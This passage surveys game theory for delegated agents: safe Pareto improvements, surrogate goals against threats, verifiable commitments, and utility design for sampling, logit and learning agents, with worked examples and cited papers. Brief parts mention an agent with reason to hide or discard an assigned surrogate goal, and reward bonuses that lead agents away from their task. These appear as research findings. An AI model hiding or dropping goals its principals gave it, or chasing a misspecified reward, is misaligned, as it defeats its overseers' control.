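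In all these models, the representative also decides only one kind of issue, and the median voter's preferences stand in for the whole district's. A legislator votes on hundreds of issues and represents people who disagree with one another. Voters who choose a parks enthusiast to win more parks may have to accept his views on policing and schools, and he also represents the voters who never wanted the parks.

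## Can agents' utilities be changed so that no principal ends up worse off?

Contracts and programs can support many cooperative outcomes, but the principals must still agree on one, and each may refuse a compromise because she expects her own agent to win. A *safe Pareto improvement* avoids this dispute. It is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as she would have been without it, however the agents would have played.

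### A dispute over a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea and illustrates it with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Both want an empty desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission, led by Alice in Aliceland and Bob in Bobbesia, and trusts it to handle the dispute better than the parliament could. Each commission chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The table gives the countries' true utilities, with Aliceland's first.

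| | Bob demands, army | Bob refrains, army | Bob demands, no army | Bob refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice refrains, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob each do better with an army, whatever the other does, so both will arm. That leaves the four cells at the top left. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war in which each country loses 3. In one equilibrium only Alice demands it, in another only Bob does, and in a third each demands it with probability 1/4. The parliaments don't know which of these to expect, or whether the commissions will reach an equilibrium at all.

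They could try to agree that both commissions will refrain, which gives each country 1. But if Aliceland's parliament expects Alice to win the desert, it will refuse to accept less than 2. It might also claim to expect this when it doesn't. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that such false claims can block a deal even when the sides' real expectations are compatible.

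Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both parliaments instead forbid their commissions to raise an army, and tell them to act on the following utilities.

| | Bob demands, no army | Bob refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands, no army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice refrains, no army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These assigned utilities differ from the true ones in one cell. If both commissions demand the desert without armies, there is no war and each country's true utility is 1, but Alice and Bob must treat this outcome as worth −3. The parliaments could arrange this by basing Alice and Bob's pay on the assigned utilities.

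The numbers are now the same as in the armed part of the original game, so Alice and Bob should play this game as they would have played the original, with "demand without an army" in place of "demand with an army". The countries then get the following:

| What the commissions do | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Alice demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
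| Only Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country does worse in any row. A parliament certain of winning loses nothing by agreeing, and one that fears a war no longer has to fear it. If the commissions would have demanded at random with probability 1/4, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. If both commissions would have been stubborn, each country's average rises from −3 to 1.

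The false number in the top left cell is essential. If the parliaments only banned armies and let Alice and Bob keep their countries' true utilities, demanding would be better for each of them whatever the other did. Both would then demand and each country would get 1, leaving a country that would otherwise have won the desert worse off. The ban is safe only if the commissions still fear each other's demands as much as before, so v has to differ from u.

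Each parliament also has to make its instructions apply only if the other gives matching ones, like the programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves. Otherwise, if Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could arm and take 5, leaving Aliceland with −5.

### The assumptions behind the comparison

An *outcome correspondence* is a claim that links the result of one game to the result of another. For example, if both commissions would demand in the original game, both will demand in the new one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a new game is a safe Pareto improvement exactly when some outcome correspondence links every outcome that could occur in the original game only to outcomes that are at least as good for every principal.

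They derive the correspondence for the desert from two assumptions:

- Agents never choose a *strictly dominated* action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play the rest of the game.
- Agents play *isomorphic* games alike. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming the actions and applying a positive affine transformation to each player's utilities.

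The first assumption lets us drop the unarmed actions from the original game, and the second links the remaining game to the new one. Neither requires us to assign probabilities or predict which equilibrium the agents will reach.

The first assumption is hard to dispute if the agents are competent. The second is more doubtful, because people react to what actions are called and what they involve. Alice may dread war for her own reasons but be much bolder when the worst she risks is a pay cut. History may also make it obvious who would back down from a military threat but not who would back down in a diplomatic quarrel. In the 2022 journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents have no conflicting preferences of their own, which is more plausible for a program than for a human commissioner.

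Finding these improvements can also take a lot of computation. Deciding whether a game has one, given the two assumptions, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game. The problem becomes manageable if the principals can invent new actions and give them any payoffs possible in the original game.

### An improvement that one side can make alone

Sometimes only one principal has to change her agent. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots each choose between two projects and share a resource that robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can steal from the resource or use it properly, and robot 2 can guard it or leave it open. Stealing is always better for robot 1's owner, so robot 2 guards the resource, which slows both robots down.

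Owner 1 can forbid her robot to steal. Robot 2 then has no reason to guard anything. The results below use Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoffs for this game, with owner 1's result listed first.

| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Stealing and guarding | Proper use and open access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

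Every outcome is better for both owners, but again the ban isn't enough. If robot 1 had its owner's true utilities, it would now never do worse by choosing project 1. It would get 5 instead of 2 if robot 2 chose project 1, and 3 either way if robot 2 chose project 2. Robot 2 would probably then choose project 1 too, for a payoff of 3, although its owner might have got 4 under the original instructions. To avoid this, owner 1 tells her robot to value the four outcomes at the old figures of 4, 1, 1 and 2. Robot 2 needs no new instructions, because each of its owner's payoffs has risen by exactly 1.

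### Giving threats a harmless target

*Surrogate goals* are meant to make threats harmless when somebody carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who might face the threat "give me money or I'll kill you". She changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If all goes well, an extortionist will now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay to prevent it, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

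The extortionist must have no reason to prefer the old threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this requirement with a commercial example. A competitor tells a business owner's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves a market. The owner has told the agent to care just as much about the competitor burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.

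Suppose the competitor would gain $500 if the business left, and the agent gives in to 60% of such threats. Threatening to run the advertisements earns her 0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 100 = $260 on average. Threatening to burn the money earns her the same amount, so she loses nothing by switching. If the advertisements would do $2,000 of damage, the switch saves the owner 0.4 × 2,000 = $800 on average, and he leaves the market as often as before.

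This works only under several conditions:

- The two threats must cost the competitor the same to carry out.
- The agent must be equally likely to give in to either.
- The competitor must believe this.
- She must not gain by making both threats at once.

Even then she is only indifferent. The owner could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the old threat, but this changes how the agent handles an ordinary threat from a competitor who has never heard of the surrogate goal. Or the owner could make the agent slightly more willing to give in to the new threat, which leaves the owner slightly worse off.

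The condition on costs is hard to meet when the competitor knows her costs and the owner doesn't. If she owns a newspaper and can run the advertisements for $50, threatening to run them is worth $280 to her, and she will keep doing it. The owner could lower the surrogate to burning $50, but a competitor who would have to pay $100 for advertisements would then have a cheaper threat available and might make more threats. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) studies this problem and notes that a threatener's costs can include damage to her reputation and the reactions of third parties, which are even harder to observe than prices.

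Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. Making threats more attractive encourages extortion, but if they become less attractive, threateners may punish people for adopting surrogate goals by targeting what those people originally cared about. Simply refusing ever to give in has the same drawback.

The surrogate goal also shouldn't matter when nobody is making threats, which is why Baumann chose something as unlikely as platinum spheres. And the agent has to keep the goal. An agent that hates platinum spheres has a reason to hide that fact, get rid of the goal, or protect itself with another surrogate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, thought this made the approach fail. Baumann replies that the agent could care about keeping its new utility function, though he admits it is unclear how to build that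 in.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether a model responded to both in the same way. Explaining the goal to the model worked much less well than training it further on examples or using three separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt doesn't reveal that the real threat is harmless, so the model has no reason to treat it more lightly. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. The further training used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and the scenarios don't show whether a real threatener would change her threat.

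### Promises that others can check

In the desert example, Bobbesia has to believe that Alice dislikes a peaceful clash of demands as much as a war. If Aliceland secretly promised to make up any pay she lost, she would demand the desert every time, and Bob couldn't tell from her demand which instructions she was following.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for improvements that use only *ex post verifiable commitments*, promises that others can check by watching what the players do. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce such promises.

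The simplest is a promise not to use certain actions. In one example, Alice is a contract lawyer who can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract that suits neither of them well. If she credibly promises not to use loopholes, he will accept a more flexible contract. They can then bargain exactly as before, but every possible result is better by 1 for each of them, and neither one's utility function has changed. Deciding whether a game has an improvement of this kind is again NP-complete.

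A *token game* is more flexible. Suppose two countries dispute part of a seaway, and each can send its navy or merely announce a claim. The left-hand payoffs below are what they expect.

| | Original dispute | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only country 1 sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

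Instead of acting, each country secretly writes down "navy" or "announce", and both choices are then revealed. The countries have promised in advance what they will do after each result. If both wrote "navy", they toss a coin to decide between fighting and joint control, which gives each an average payoff of −4. If only country 1 wrote "navy", they hold a lottery between two divisions of the seaway that they would never reach by default. One gives country 1 a payoff of 8 and country 2 a payoff of −1, and the other does the reverse. The first has a two-thirds chance, so the average payoff is 5 for country 1 and 2 for country 2.

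Each payoff in the token game is 0.6 times the original payoff plus 2, so the games are isomorphic and the countries should write down the actions they would otherwise have taken. Each result is at least as good for both countries as the corresponding result in the original game. The countries act on their own utilities throughout, and anyone who sees the papers and the lottery can check that they kept their promises.

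Token games don't always help, though. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game, no isomorphic token game is a safe improvement if default play could lead to two different Pareto-optimal payoff pairs. Neither pair can change, because any change would hurt one of the players. The isomorphism transforms each player's payoffs by a positive affine function, and such a function leaves all payoffs unchanged if it leaves two different ones unchanged, so the bad outcomes can't improve either. If none of the default outcomes is Pareto optimal, an improvement always exists.

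By this theorem, a token game for the desert would have to leave the war at −3 for each country, because the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all Pareto optimal. Assigned utilities avoid this problem by letting Alice and Bob treat an outcome as worth −3 when it is really worth 1 to their countries. In this case, promises about actions are easier to check than a change in v but don't replace it.

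The countries could also avoid the difficulty if each could prove what it would have done by default. They could then promise not to make demands whenever both would have made them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if all players can prove their default choices, a safe improvement exists whenever default play might end in an outcome that isn't Pareto optimal. But players rarely have such proof.

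Their later paper adds money to token games. Players may promise to destroy some of their own money, pay each other, or trade with an outsider. The last option works in almost any game in which the players' total payoff isn't fixed, including the desert. Suppose the payoffs are sums of money, and an outsider thinks there is a 1/16 chance that both countries will write "demand". He pays each country 0.25 in advance. If both write it, they don't fight, get 1 each, and pay him 4 each. Each country then ends up with −2.75 instead of −3, and in every other outcome it is also better off by 0.25. The outsider breaks even on average. The countries don't have to agree on how likely a clash is, since only the outsider is betting on it, but he would want to be sure they hadn't secretly arranged to avoid one.

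In computer experiments on randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did.

### Choosing a game for someone else

The same reasoning can help a third party choose which game others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) replaces the principals' agreement with a choice by a single party, such as a friend of the players or an auction designer.

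Suppose a friend could double every payoff in the negotiation between the homeowner's broker and the buyer, and then add 4. The new game is isomorphic to the original, and none of the original payoffs was negative, so both sides would be better off however they would have played. If the friend could instead replace the new game with a fixed payoff of 5 for each side, whether to do so would depend on how likely both sides were to hold firm and get only 4 each.

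The chooser can rank outcomes by any criterion, such as an auctioneer's revenue. Under arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so it too can be impractical for large collections of games. But Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if the assumptions meet a certain condition, as their two standard ones do, repeating simple inferences efficiently finds every safe improvement that the assumptions imply. For example, if game A corresponds to game B and B corresponds to C, we can infer how A corresponds to C.

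### Whether each side would agree

The sides may fail to agree on a change that is safe for everyone because they prefer different ones. In the desert example, replacing war with the peaceful outcome (1, 1) is a safe improvement. Giving Aliceland the whole desert instead of war is also safe, since Bobbesia prefers 0 to −3, but Bobbesia would rather get the whole desert itself. If each insists on its favourite, they agree on no change and war remains possible.

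In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask what each side would do on its own, given its beliefs about the other. The principals submit programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. Slot 1 gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This can happen even when both assistants choose sensibly, because each may think the other is likely to yield.

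A *renegotiation program* starts with the program its principal would otherwise have submitted. If the other program can also renegotiate, it works out what the two original programs would have done. If that outcome is bad for both, it proposes a better one, and the programs switch only if their proposals match. Two such programs might replace a clash over slots 1 and 2 with a meeting in slot 3.

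DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each principal will always prefer some renegotiation program to one that can't renegotiate, under two conditions. She must be certain that nobody will treat her worse for being willing to renegotiate, and she must choose to renegotiate when it makes no difference to her expected payoff. They then let the programs propose sets of acceptable outcomes, which reduces the need to guess exactly what the other side will propose. Under similar assumptions, each principal is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff she gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1, the same as she would get from slot 3.

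Intuitively, the other side has no reason to bargain harder to reach the fallback, because the fallback gives it no more than accepting your demands in full would. But this guarantees each side only what it would get from its worst possible surrender. In the desert example, one Pareto-optimal outcome has Aliceland armed and Bobbesia unarmed, which gives Bobbesia −5, so the guarantee doesn't protect Bobbesia from a war in which it loses 3.

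The proof may also need repair. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, says in its 2026 research agenda that the published program offers its fallback unconditionally, so a rival has little to lose by bargaining more aggressively against it. The Center suggests making the offer only if the rival doesn't do this, but doesn't claim to have confirmed that the change works.

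### Bargaining over the baseline

A change is "safe" relative to what the agents would have done by default, and the principals may alter that default once they expect the change. Suppose Bob would demand the desert a quarter of the time. Under the original instructions, an Alice who always demanded it would earn her country an average of 0.75, the same as one who never did. Under the new instructions she would earn it 1.75, because a clash now gives Aliceland 1 instead of −3. Aliceland's parliament therefore has a reason to replace her, before the talks begin, with an agent who always demands the desert. Bobbesia may foresee this and refuse to take part.

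The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might reassure the other side. *Participation independence* means your agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. *Foreknowledge independence* means it demands what it would have demanded if you had known all along the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60% of a prize whether or not the other side takes part satisfies the first condition. It violates the second if you would have told it to demand 50% had you known the other side would refuse.

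Foreknowledge independence is harder to achieve, because every earlier decision about the agent could reflect the expectation that conflict will be harmless. Researchers disagree about whether it is necessary, but if it is, the order of decisions matters. An agent that already has a surrogate goal is as averse to the surrogate threat as its principal is to the real one, so it has no reason to make reckless demands. But a principal who sets the demands before giving the agent a surrogate goal has a reason to make them reckless, because she knows that threats will soon be harmless to her.

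The agenda's practical concern is that AI systems or their developers might rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, a precautionary rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval could stop it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would have this effect, to study when each party would accept an improvement, and to prepare for delegating some of that research to AI. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

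Oesterheld has raised a more basic difficulty. Even if the new instructions are better for Aliceland than telling Alice to do her best for the country, Aliceland could do something else, such as publicly ordering her to arm and demand the desert whatever happens. If Bob believes the order, he refrains, and Aliceland gets 2 for certain. As with the stubborn broker, it doesn't follow from the definition of a safe Pareto improvement that Aliceland should give up the chance to move first. One reply is to look for changes that make everyone better off whatever strategies they start from, including such orders. Renegotiation programs attempt this. For example, Aliceland could keep its order but add an offer to settle peacefully if Bobbesia turned out to have given the same one.

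## What if the agent chooses by sampling instead of exact maximisation?

The argument for sharing u in a decision problem assumed that the agent always picks an option with the highest expected utility, but many agents don't. A new broker may judge a neighbourhood by the one sale he handled there, and a program may rate a move by simulating a few random futures. With agents like these, setting v = u can be a mistake even when nobody reacts to them, and two utility functions that represent the same preferences can produce different behaviour.

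### Two models of an inexact agent

*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) describes an agent who tries each action once, in reality or in his head, and then takes the one with the best result. He doesn't calculate averages or form beliefs about other players. In a game, the results of his trials depend on what the other players actually do. The players are in a *sampling equilibrium* if their trials lead them to choose actions with the same probabilities that generated the trials. A more careful agent tries each action k times and compares the averages, so he gets closer to exact maximisation as k grows.

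In *logit choice*, the agent knows the expected utility v(a) of each action a but doesn't always take the best one. He chooses a with probability

exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)),

where the sum runs over all his actions b. An action worth one unit more than another is e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. If all the players choose this way, each responding to the others' probabilities, they are in a logit equilibrium. This is the most common form of *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995.

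An agent who samples makes mistakes about what his actions are worth, while a quantal response agent knows what they are worth but makes mistakes in choosing. Osawa (2026) notes in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* that sampling models have often fitted play in experiments better than quantal response has.

### An aligned agent with one trial

Suppose a safe action yields 1, and a risky one yields 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky action yields 1.2 on average, so an exact maximiser with the principal's utility would take it. An aligned agent who tries each action once takes the risky one only if its trial yields 3. The principal's average payoff is therefore 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.08.

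The principal gets the full 1.2 from an agent whose v ranks the risky action's 0 above the safe action's 1, because he takes the risky action whatever the result of his trial. There is no opponent here, so the distortion helps only by cancelling the agent's error.

The same v does harm in other problems. If the risky action pays 3 with probability 0.2, its expected payoff is only 0.6, but the distorted agent still takes it every time, while the aligned one-trial agent averages 0.92. The distorted agent does better exactly when the probability is between 1/3 and 1, which is when the risky action is the right choice. If the principal considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, both agents average 1.5, while an exact maximiser would average 1.67.

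The principal may also need the opposite distortion. Suppose the risky action pays 2 nine times out of ten and −20 otherwise, so it loses 0.2 on average. An aligned one-trial agent takes it 90% of the time, because his one trial usually yields 2, which is more than the safe action's 1. The principal would then want a v that ranks the safe payoff of 1 above the risky payoff of 2.

With one trial, only the order of the outcomes matters. If both judged by a single trial, the broker whose v was the square of the owner's u would make the same choices as an aligned broker, although the two brokers disagree about many gambles.

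More trials bring the agent closer to exact maximisation, but not steadily. These are the results for the aligned agent in the first example:

| Trials of each action | Chance of taking the risky action | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.10 |
| 20 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 91% | 1.18 |

Two trials are better than four because a single 3 in two trials gives an average of 1.5, which is more than the safe option's 1, while a single 3 in four trials gives only 0.75. As the number of trials grows without limit, the average approaches the true expected utility, the agent's mistakes disappear, and the argument for v = u applies again.

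With several trials, the principal can use a gentler distortion that keeps the outcomes in the right order. If the agent makes four trials and v values the 0 at 0.4, he takes the risky action whenever he sees at least one 3. This happens 87% of the time, and she averages 1.17. In the problem where the risky action is worth only 0.6, the same distortion lowers her average from 0.93 to 0.76.

### Why the scale of v matters in logit choice

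Multiplying a utility function by 2 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it changes how often a logit agent takes each action. In the first example, the two actions have expected utilities of 1 and 1.2. If v = u, the agent takes the risky action 55% of the time and the principal's average utility is 1.11. If v = 10u, he takes it 88% of the time and her average utility is 1.18. Adding a constant to v has no effect, because it multiplies every term in the formula by the same number.

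In a decision problem, the principal wants the scale a in v = a·u to be as large as possible. As a increases, her average utility rises at a rate equal to the variance of the actions' expected utilities, weighted by how often the agent chooses each action. Variance is never negative, so a larger scale never hurts her.

Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, show that if utilities lie between 0 and 1, an agent with n actions and scale λ gets an average utility at most (1 + ln(nλ))/λ below that of the best action. With two actions, this limit is about 0.06 at a scale of 100 and 0.009 at 1,000.

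The answer is more complicated if the designer can't raise the scale freely. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 to the principal, and v must lie between 0 and 3. Using v = 3u gives her an average of 0.931. Setting v to 3 for the best option and 0 for the other two gives her 0.950, because the agent chooses the second-best option less often.

To see why, let p be the probability of choosing an option. Raising v slightly for that option changes the principal's average utility at the rate p × (the option's u − her current average). So she should raise v for every option that is better than her current average and lower it for every option that is worse, until each value reaches a limit. This makes the agent's preferences very crude. If the best option becomes unavailable, he is equally likely to choose the option worth 0.9 or the one worth 0, while the agent with v = 3u would choose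 the 0.9 option about 94% of the time.

### Rewards for planners that cannot search everything

Computer scientists reached a similar conclusion in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns or plans how to act from numerical rewards. Around 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues proposed a framework for what became known as the *optimal reward problem* in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The designer judges results by one reward function and looks for a reward function to give the agent that leads to the best results by that standard. This is the two-stage model with limited agents and no opponent.

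A planner that searches by random simulation can choose badly. Suppose a robot can take a token worth 1 or enter a building that holds a prize worth 3. Inside are two junctions with two doors each, and a wrong door ends the trip with nothing. The robot rates each first move by simulating random choices afterwards. Random choices reach the prize a quarter of the time, so the robot values entering the building at 0.75 and takes the token.

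More simulations wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the 0.75 more precisely. That value is too low because the simulations choose doors at random. If the robot went in, it would simulate again at each junction, pick the right door both times and collect the prize. The designer can correct the estimate by adding a reward of 0.6 for getting through the first junction. Half of the random simulations collect that reward, so the estimated value of entering rises to 1.05. The robot then enters, and the designer gets 3 instead of 1.

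In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued that well-designed rewards can improve agents with computational limits, and reported experiments where this happened for several common limits. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh then gave a method for adjusting the reward while the agent is running, in small steps that improve results by the designer's standard.

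Extra rewards can also mislead an agent. If the reward at the first junction were more than 2, the robot would enter the building even when it held no prize. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a real case, the "noisy TV problem". Designers often reward a program for reaching unfamiliar states so that it will explore. A source of random noise is always unfamiliar, so the program may stay near it and neglect its task. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, programs with one such bonus tend to seek out risky situations, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

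Later theory kept the distinction between the two sets of goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out when a reward for each step can represent a goal, and treats separately the case where the goal belongs to a designer. When such a reward exists, it is unique up to a positive scale factor. Adding a constant can change the agent's behaviour, since an extra 1 per step could give it a reason never to finish. Rescaling the reward doesn't affect an exact maximiser's choices, but it can change a logit agent's behaviour.

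### When an opponent has to trust the agent

The advice to make the scale as large as possible can fail once somebody responds to the agent. Suppose an opponent decides whether to trust the agent, who then cooperates or defects. Defecting adds 1 to the principal's utility, and being trusted adds 5. The opponent knows the agent's v, including its scale, and trusts the agent if the probability of cooperation is at least 0.25.

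The agent is aligned and uses logit choice. Defecting is worth 1 more to him than cooperating, whether or not the opponent trusts him, so at scale a he cooperates with probability 1/(1 + eᵃ).

| Scale of v | Chance of cooperation | Principal's utility | Her utility if trust were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 5.62 | 5.62 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.73 | 5.73 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.88 | 5.88 |
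| 5 | 0.7% | 0.99 | 5.99 |

With trust fixed, this is a decision problem and a larger scale is better. When the opponent responds, the best scale is ln 3 (about 1.10), where the agent cooperates a quarter of the time and the principal gets 5.75. That is also the most she could get by publicly committing to a probability of cooperation. Every agent in the table except the one at scale 0 shares her preferences over all lotteries, so here she gets commitment value from an aligned agent by using the scale to set the noise in his choices.

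The principal probably shouldn't aim for a scale of exactly 1.10. The opponent can't learn the scale by asking the agent which lotteries he prefers, because every positive scale gives the same answers. The opponent could watch how often the agent cooperates, but after 100 choices the observed frequency would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. A scale of 0.5 leaves the principal only 0.13 worse off than the best scale, while one slightly too large leaves her nearly 5 worse off.

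Noise on the opponent's side strengthens this argument. Suppose the opponent also uses logit choice, and her gain from trusting is 20(p − 0.25), where p is the chance of cooperation. In the resulting quantal response equilibrium, a scale of 1 gives the principal only 3.70, because the opponent trusts the agent 59% of the time. The best scale is about 0.1, which gives the principal 5.47 with an agent that chooses each action close to half the time.

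All of this fails if the principal can change the scale without the opponent seeing it, as with a secret contract. The principal would then want the largest scale available, whatever the opponent expects.

The result changes if the agent tries each action once and picks the one that yielded more. Suppose the opponent, who still maximises exactly, trusts him with probability t. Cooperating yields 5 if she trusts him and 0 if she doesn't, and defecting yields 6 or 1. An aligned agent therefore cooperates only if she trusted him when he tried cooperating but not when he tried defecting, which happens with probability t(1 − t). At t = 1/2 this is 0.25, just enough to make her willing to trust him half the time. The principal then gets 3.25, compared with 1 from an agent who maximises exactly. But a slightly more demanding opponent would never trust this agent, and there is also an equilibrium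 with no trust at all.

The principal can do better with a v that counts being trusted but not the extra 1 from defecting. If the agent breaks ties with a coin toss, he then cooperates half the time whatever t is, so the opponent always trusts him and the principal gets 5.5. An exact maximiser with the same v would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the opponent would have less reason to rely on him.

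These examples are invented. There seems to be no published theorem on which utility a principal should give a one-trial or logit agent in order to influence players who respond to it. The closest work is on populations of sampling players, or on agents that learn from repeated play.

### Populations of sampling players

In Osawa's model, each player instead samples the actions of k other people, treats them as typical of the population, and uses them to make a logit choice between his own actions. Osawa shows that, for large samples, the result is close to a logit equilibrium of a game with slightly different payoffs. One of the changes is a *variance premium*, which favours actions whose payoffs are harder to estimate.

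This premium arises because overestimating an action can raise its chance of being chosen by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. Suppose a logit agent has three equally good actions, and his estimate for one of them is always off by 2, up or down with equal probability. An overestimate raises his chance of choosing that action from 33% to 79%, while an underestimate lowers it only to 6%, so on average he chooses it 43% of the time. To bring this back to a third, the principal would have to lower v for that action by about 0.75.

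Small samples can also determine which equilibrium a population reaches. In one of Osawa's examples, two people get 2 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. An exact maximiser chooses the first action only if he thinks more than a third of the others do. If people instead observe two others and respond without logit noise, they choose the first action whenever at least one of those two does. When a share x of the population chooses it, the chance of seeing at least one such person is 2x − x². If everyone revised at once in each round, a starting share of 10% would rise to 19%, 34%, 57% and then 81%. Exact maximisers who knew the starting share would all choose the second action.

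Sampling lets someone who designs the whole population change its behaviour with a smaller utility bonus. In the earlier stag hunt, a hunter gets 4 from a shared stag, 0 from hunting it alone and 3 from a hare. If 10% of the population hunts the stag, exact maximisers need an extra 2.6 units of utility to join in. Hunters who observe two others need just over 1, because they will then hunt the stag whenever they see at least one of the two doing so. A single principal with one agent in a large population couldn't change the population's behaviour this way.

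Bairagya and Chakraborty (2025), in *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game*, ask whether natural selection would favour one-trial players over exact maximisers. In their game, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T, where T < S < 0. When a player's partner cooperates with probability x, her trial of cooperation yields 1 with probability x, and she then cooperates. If it yields S, she cooperates only if her trial of defection yields T. Her probability of cooperating is again 2x − x², so two one-trial players move towards full cooperation unless both start out certain to defect. With S = −1 and T = −1.5, two exact maximisers end up defecting if each initially puts the chance that the other cooperates below 29%.

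Bairagya and Chakraborty then averaged the two types' payoffs against each other over all possible starting beliefs. Exact maximisers could never invade a population of one-trial players, while one-trial players could invade a population of exact maximisers for most values of S and T. The calculation is numerical and assumes that players know each other's type.

The result depends heavily on T being negative. In an ordinary stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator gives at least as high a payoff as mutual defection, so T is between 0 and 1. A one-trial player then cooperates only when her trial of cooperation succeeds, which has probability x, so her trials no longer push her towards cooperation. Bairagya and Chakraborty justify the lower T by people's concern for their reputation. They also measure success with the modified payoffs, so their study compares ways of choosing with a given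 utility function, not different utility functions.

### Owners who mislead their own learning agents

An agent can also learn from repeated play. Its *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed action in every round, and a *no-regret* learning rule drives average regret per round towards zero. One such rule, multiplicative weights, applies logit choice to the total each action would have earned so far.

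In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study whether an owner should report her true preferences to such an agent when she enters them once and then lets it play. In one example, two firms' agents choose quantities. An owner who understates her cost per unit to her agent gets the same effect as paying a sales bonus in the earlier duopoly. She gains if only she does it, but both owners lose if both do it.

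A secret bonus gave an owner no advantage in a single round. But when learning agents play repeatedly, the false report can work even if nobody sees it, because the rival's agent learns from the quantities that the first agent produces and cuts its own output.

Two owners with no costs will report honestly because they have nothing to understate. If one firm has a large enough cost advantage, its owner may understate her cost so far that the rival leaves the market, which can raise her own profit.

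Kolumbus and Nisan also show that an owner with a dominant action can still gain by misreporting her preferences, provided she could do better by committing to a different strategy and has enough freedom in what she reports. In their example, one owner can raise her payoff from 2 to nearly 3.5 by misreporting. When the other owner also misreports in response, their payoffs end up near 3 and 4, which is better for both than honesty.

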